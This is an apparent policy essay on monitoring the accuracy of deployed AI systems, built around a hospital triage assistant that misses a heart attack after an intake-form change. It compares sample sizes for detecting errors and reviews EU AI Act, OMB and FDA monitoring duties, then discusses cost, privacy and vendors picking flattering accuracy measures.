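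Suppose 50 hospitals use the same triage assistant, which reads each arriving patient's intake form and suggests how long that person can safely wait. Each hospital sees 2,000 emergency patients a week. One of them redesigns its form, and nobody notices that the assistant no longer receives what is typed under "other symptoms". That evening a woman who is having a heart attack arrives with nausea, and the receptionist types "pain in jaw" in that box. The assistant suggests a two-hour wait.

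The developer's log shows a patient with nausea and a suggested wait of two hours. A grader who read it would probably pass the answer, which was reasonable for the symptoms the assistant received. The nurse can see the patient holding her jaw and may overrule the assistant, but can't tell whether the mistake was a one-off. A few hours later, a blood test reveals the heart attack, and the hospital has both the rating and the diagnosis. It also knows when the form changed, but not whether the other 49 hospitals have the same problem or whether the developer updated the model that week. An outside auditor who tests the assistant with invented cases would include the jaw pain in the request, get the right answer and find nothing wrong.

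| | What they see | Spot-check | Verification measure | Usage signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, answers and software changes for all 50 hospitals, if contracts allow | Grade a random sample from the written record | How quickly nurses accept a rating | Overruled ratings and empty boxes, by hospital |
| Hospital | Diagnoses, local changes and its own staff | Compare a random sample of ratings with final diagnoses | Planted errors in simulated cases | Incident reports, and patients whom staff later move up the queue |
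| Nurse | One patient and one rating | None, beyond judging that rating | Their own check | Overruling the rating or reporting it |
| Auditor | Answers to the auditor's own cases | None on real traffic, only repeated tests | None | Published complaints |

The developer is most likely to find this fault through a signal that can be read without medical knowledge. If 30% of the hospital's requests normally include other symptoms and that share drops to zero overnight, software can raise an alarm the next morning.

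Grading would take much longer. Say the lost box raises this hospital's error rate from 5% to 15%. Across all 50 hospitals the rate rises only to 5.2%, and by the earlier sample-size formula the developer would need about 190,000 grades in each period to detect the change, even if its graders had the diagnoses. The hospital alone would need about 140 grades in each period. But if a model update raises the error rate from 5% to 7% everywhere, the hospital would need 2,200 grades in each period, more than the number of patients it sees in a week. The 50 hospitals together could reach that total by grading 44 each.

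Deployers don't see every outcome either. If the woman had gone home and another hospital had treated her, the first hospital might never have learned of its mistake. A benefits office's assistant may wrongly tell someone she doesn't qualify for housing support. If she believes it and never applies, the office has no file to sample, and it hears only from people who doubted the answer enough to appeal.

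### The EU AI Act

The Act gives providers and deployers separate duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that commissions a triage assistant and runs it under its own name is therefore both provider and deployer.

The monitoring duties cover only high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the high-risk uses. They include emergency patient triage and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but not telling residents when the council collects their recycling.

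*Article 72*, in the amended text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the risks, and the data must let providers evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 72 sets no sample size, schedule or maximum error rate. Providers could still hardly comply without measuring something, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires them to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

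Deployers have a looser duty. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, they must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. A hospital must compare 200 ratings a month with final diagnoses if the instructions say so, but if they only recommend vigilance, a regulator probably could not demand more. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short to preserve a baseline from the previous year.

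The duties are firmer once someone has found a problem. A hospital with reason to think the assistant presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately. The missed heart attack would count as one if it seriously harmed the patient's health. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% would count only if the hospital could connect it to such harm.

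The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the deployers' duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect until the later dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which would leave some providers three months to use it.

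### US federal agencies

The American rules for government use of AI are already in force. Vought (2025) set them out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. The memorandum, M-25-21, gave federal agencies until April 2026 to document that they follow its minimum practices for high-impact AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used as a principal basis for diagnosing patients or deciding on benefits, so it would cover the triage assistant in a federal veterans' hospital.

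Agencies must test such systems and have people review them periodically, "where feasible", to find any harm to their performance or security. The monitoring must be designed to detect changes in the system, the data or the context of use, which could include a redesigned intake form. Agencies must also let users and the public give feedback where appropriate.

The wording requires this process but sets no numerical requirement, so it would apparently allow a hospital to review 20 cases a quarter. If all 20 were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't perform "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what that level is.

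An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the officer certifies them. Agencies have to publish a summary of each waiver, but not their error rates. The memorandum binds agencies rather than their suppliers, so an agency that needs a developer's change log has to require it in the contract.

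### The FDA and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has not yet made measuring accuracy in use a general requirement. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how hospitals and manufacturers define their metrics, what triggers a closer look, how they balance expert review with automatic monitoring, and how they protect patients' privacy. It noted that tests on old data or fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. The request set no requirements, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

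In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the monitoring methods it describes include repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA also asked how to divide this work between manufacturers, hospitals and others, and how a manufacturer should detect changes to a model that another company supplies. The agency states on its page for the paper that the paper is not guidance and doesn't address whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

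Binding rules could be a long way off, and even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and drafting guidance on generative AI.

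Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device it has sold. But Coleman (2025) reports in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). According to a doctor's blog post, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data for public dashboards. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, the full results will not be ready before spring 2028. For now, American hospitals have to arrange their own monitoring. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, advised hospitals that buy such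 devices to agree on how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

| Rule | Who must act | Measured error rate | Written plan | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 72 | Provider | Not explicitly | Yes | Collect and analyse performance data |
| EU, Article 26 | Deployer | Only if the instructions call for one | No | Monitor, report, suspend use, keep logs |
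| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agency | No | A plan for stopping use | Testing and human review, where feasible |
| FDA papers of 2025 and 2026 | Nobody | No | No | No |
| FDA order under section 522 | The manufacturer named in the order | Depends on the order | Yes, for the FDA to approve | Collect and analyse data |

None of these rules explicitly requires anyone to measure how often users check answers. The EU requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and OMB requires training for operators, but an organisation could do both without knowing whether its staff catch any errors.

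### Why monitoring might have to be compulsory

An organisation that looks for errors in its AI system pays for the search and may then lose customers or face lawsuits over what it finds. A competitor that never checks the answers its system gives users has no bad figures to disclose. Unless they are required to check, many organisations will therefore do so less than their users would want, which may be one reason so many US hospitals were not monitoring their AI systems in 2024.

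A survey by ECRI suggests that many health organisations don't know how often their AI tools fail. Of 124 respondents, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small, and it can't give an error rate because it counts people rather than outputs. It is still worrying that 35% were unsure, since most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whose job is to know. ECRI also says that no central body in US health care tracks how often AI tools are wrong, though it has an interest in the matter because it runs a reporting network that it would like hospitals to use.

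Developers and hospitals see different evidence, which is another reason to require them by law to share it. Finding the cause of a wrong rating may take both the hospital's diagnosis and the developer's change log. A contract can provide for the exchange, but the hospital's lawyers may not want to send evidence of a mistake, and a developer has little reason to ask for it.

Compulsory monitoring could also let useful products reach patients sooner. The FDA asked in August whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That exchange is reasonable if the monitoring could detect the relevant harm and somebody has the power to withdraw the device; otherwise, patients would just bear more risk.

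### Cost, privacy and flattering measures

Businesses worry about cost and delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and model developers, but hospitals would also bear a real burden. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take one hospital about 110 hours of grading in each period, while 50 hospitals sharing the work would need only a little over two hours each. The workload is therefore a good reason not to make every hospital monitor alone, but a weaker reason not to monitor at all.

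Coleman would limit the burden by monitoring only devices that give objective grounds for concern about the consistency of their outputs. The American Hospital Association also wants monitoring to be proportionate to risk, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Both approaches save work, but Coleman's depends on somebody noticing a problem first. The triage assistant in the example gave consistent, plausible answers and would have raised no concern. A better compromise would be to grade a small random sample of outputs from every high-risk device, and to grade more where the sample or a usage signal suggests a problem.

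Privacy is a harder problem because graders have to read real cases, and a triage record may contain some of the most sensitive facts about a person. Hospitals can do the grading themselves and send the developer only the number of ratings checked and the number wrong. This protects patients, but the developer can't see why the ratings were wrong, and each hospital's graders may apply a different standard. Having several hospitals grade the same few anonymised cases would show how far their standards differ. The EU handles a similar conflict in policing by excluding police forces' sensitive operational data from both monitoring duties. This protects investigations, but providers may learn least about errors that could help send someone to prison.

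Finally, a company that must monitor accuracy but can choose the measure may choose one that makes it look good. Suppose an AI assistant assesses 2,000 patients a week at a hospital, and 100 of them are emergencies. It misses 20 of the emergencies and wrongly rates 40 other patients as emergencies. With 60 errors in 2,000 assessments, the developer can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy, even though the assistant misses one emergency in five.

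Regulators can prevent this by specifying the measure before anyone collects the data. The Commission's template could require providers to report how many patients they sampled, how they chose them, how many were emergencies and how many emergencies the system missed. Publishing these counts would probably work better than setting a pass mark, which gives a company a reason to grade leniently when the result is close. Companies could still grade leniently to impress customers, so an independent body should regrade a random part of the sample. M-25-21 already requires an independent reviewer within the agency for the impact assessment before launch, but it doesn't explicitly require one for the periodic reviews afterward.
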